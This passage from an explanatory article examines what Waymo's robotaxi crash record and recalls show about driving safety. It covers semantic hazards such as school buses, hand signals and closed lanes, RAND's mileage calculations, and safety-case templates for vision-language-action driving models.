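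A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January involved both kinds of hazard. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. With the same reaction time and braking as before, that takes about 7.4 metres, while a car travelling at 15 mph could have stopped in 6.6 metres. Obstacle detection let the car respond once the child appeared, but the reasons to slow down earlier were the school, the other children nearby and the crossing guard. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in such places.

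### Other hazards defined by meaning

School buses are one example of a hazard that depends on what something means rather than the space it occupies. Waymo's cars have had trouble with several others:

- **Traffic signals.** In December 2025 a power failure put traffic lights out in San Francisco. Lung and Carlson report that the robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Stopping avoided a collision at the junction but obstructed the road.
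- **Hand signals.** One car followed an officer's directions at a junction, lost sight of the officer and was then in a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car needed to understand the gesture and to remember the instruction while the officer was hidden.
- **Closed lanes.** Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in California, and the state barred them from its freeways in November 2026. A closed lane may be empty, so an obstacle check can find nothing wrong.
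- **Police road blocks.** Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes a car that tried to pass a rolling road block, in which police deliberately hold back the traffic behind them.

Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 over problems with closed lanes and hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Emergency scenes can combine several of these problems, as when an officer waves traffic past a red light and into a lane that is normally closed.

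A car can also detect a hazard correctly and still respond wrongly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that detected a flooded, possibly impassable lane on a higher-speed road and slowed but did not stop, a response that a better water detector would not correct.

### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research organisation RAND, set out the problem of proving safety by mileage in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive

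3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting cars on sale.

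Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to the first figure, but that figure applies only to a record without a death. Waymo's published table combines deaths with serious injuries and lists three such crashes. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, Waymo would need to drive about 32 times as far as it has. Its mileage is much more informative about injuries because they are more common, so the estimated reduction in injury crashes has a fairly narrow confidence interval.

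The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change. Quartz puts Waymo's total at more than 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet drove roughly 17 million miles a month that spring. At that pace, one version of the software would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Waymo began replacing its August 2025 release after 11 weeks. At the 2026 pace, the fleet would drive about 43 million miles in that time, and even a version with the average American traffic death rate would have about a 60% chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

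The school-bus fault shows why miles driven by earlier versions may not be evidence that a new version is safe. The existing features for priority vehicles had not caused this behaviour until the prediction method changed. The update then gave thousands of cars the same fault. Waymo uses a separate safety case before deployment. It treats its crash record as a check afterwards, and does not consider that record sufficient for approving a release.

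The record provides weaker evidence for each city than for the whole fleet. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes over 8.6 million miles, but average human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over that distance. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. A city with snow or different road markings would add conditions that the existing record hardly covers.

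### What the record shows about perception

The record does put an upper limit on how often some perception errors led to injury. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million miles, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 14. Errors in detecting pedestrians therefore led to injury at most about once in 19 million miles, averaged over the roads and software versions in the record. A fleet that often failed to detect people in its path would probably have had many more such crashes.

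Waymo's crash record does not show how often the detector misses someone. A less accurate detector could produce the same number of crashes as a good one if its car drove more cautiously. Tracking, braking and other people's alertness also keep some of the detector's errors from causing harm. If Waymo changed how its cars approach crossings, the same detector might lead to a different crash rate.

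Some crashes are also hard to attribute to a component. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and the reduction in these collisions is only 48%. Another driver may have failed to stop behind a Waymo car that was braking properly, or the Waymo car may have braked for a false detection. An assessor would need the records of each crash to distinguish these cases, and records of needless braking that caused no crash to estimate how often the cars brake needlessly.

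### When one model does the driving

Waymo could trace the autumn fault to a change in its prediction method. If a single network turned camera images directly into steering and braking, an engineer might know only that the car had stopped and then moved off. The network might have missed the stop arm, predicted the wrong movement or learned to keep out of the way of buses, and each problem would need different training data to fix.

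Salay and colleagues' formula multiplies the probability of a perception error by the probability that the error causes a crash. With a single network, engineers may be unable to measure the two probabilities separately, but they can still run the whole system through thousands of scenes with school buses and count how often it drives past one. This tests the behaviour that matters, but they have to repeat it after each retraining and with other speeds, roads and traffic.

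They can also run the same scene with the stop arm extended and retracted. If the car behaves identically, it is probably not using the arm in that scene. Or they can train the network to output the arm's position as well. This can reveal some failures, but an accurate position does not show that the driving commands depend on it, because the network might correctly identify an extended arm while the car still drives on.

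*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) considers SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that also takes instructions in ordinary language. It combines camera images and text to produce driving commands and written explanations. A passenger might tell such a car to overtake or reverse when that would be dangerous.

Yu and colleagues' method starts with a standard hazard analysis, in which engineers list the system's functions and nine driving situations, such as crossing a junction, overtaking and reversing, and work out what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. The method adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. It then provides one argument template for showing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another for showing that it accepts suitable ones. The second is needed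 because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first but never reach its destination.

Remote assistance adds a source of error that safety cases for object detectors do not cover. In Austin, the remote agent's "No" worked much like an instruction to proceed. A safety case could require the car to reject such an answer when its cameras show an extended stop arm.

The templates still depend on perception. To reject an instruction to overtake a school bus, SimLingo has to distinguish the bus from a parked lorry and recognise its signals. Correct processing of camera images is one of the goals in Yu and colleagues' safety case, and it needs its own evidence. In that case, SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, so any evidence from those runs would need further support before it could justify driving past real buses. The nine situations describe the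 car's manoeuvre, so "overtaking" includes both the lorry and the school bus until an engineer separates them.
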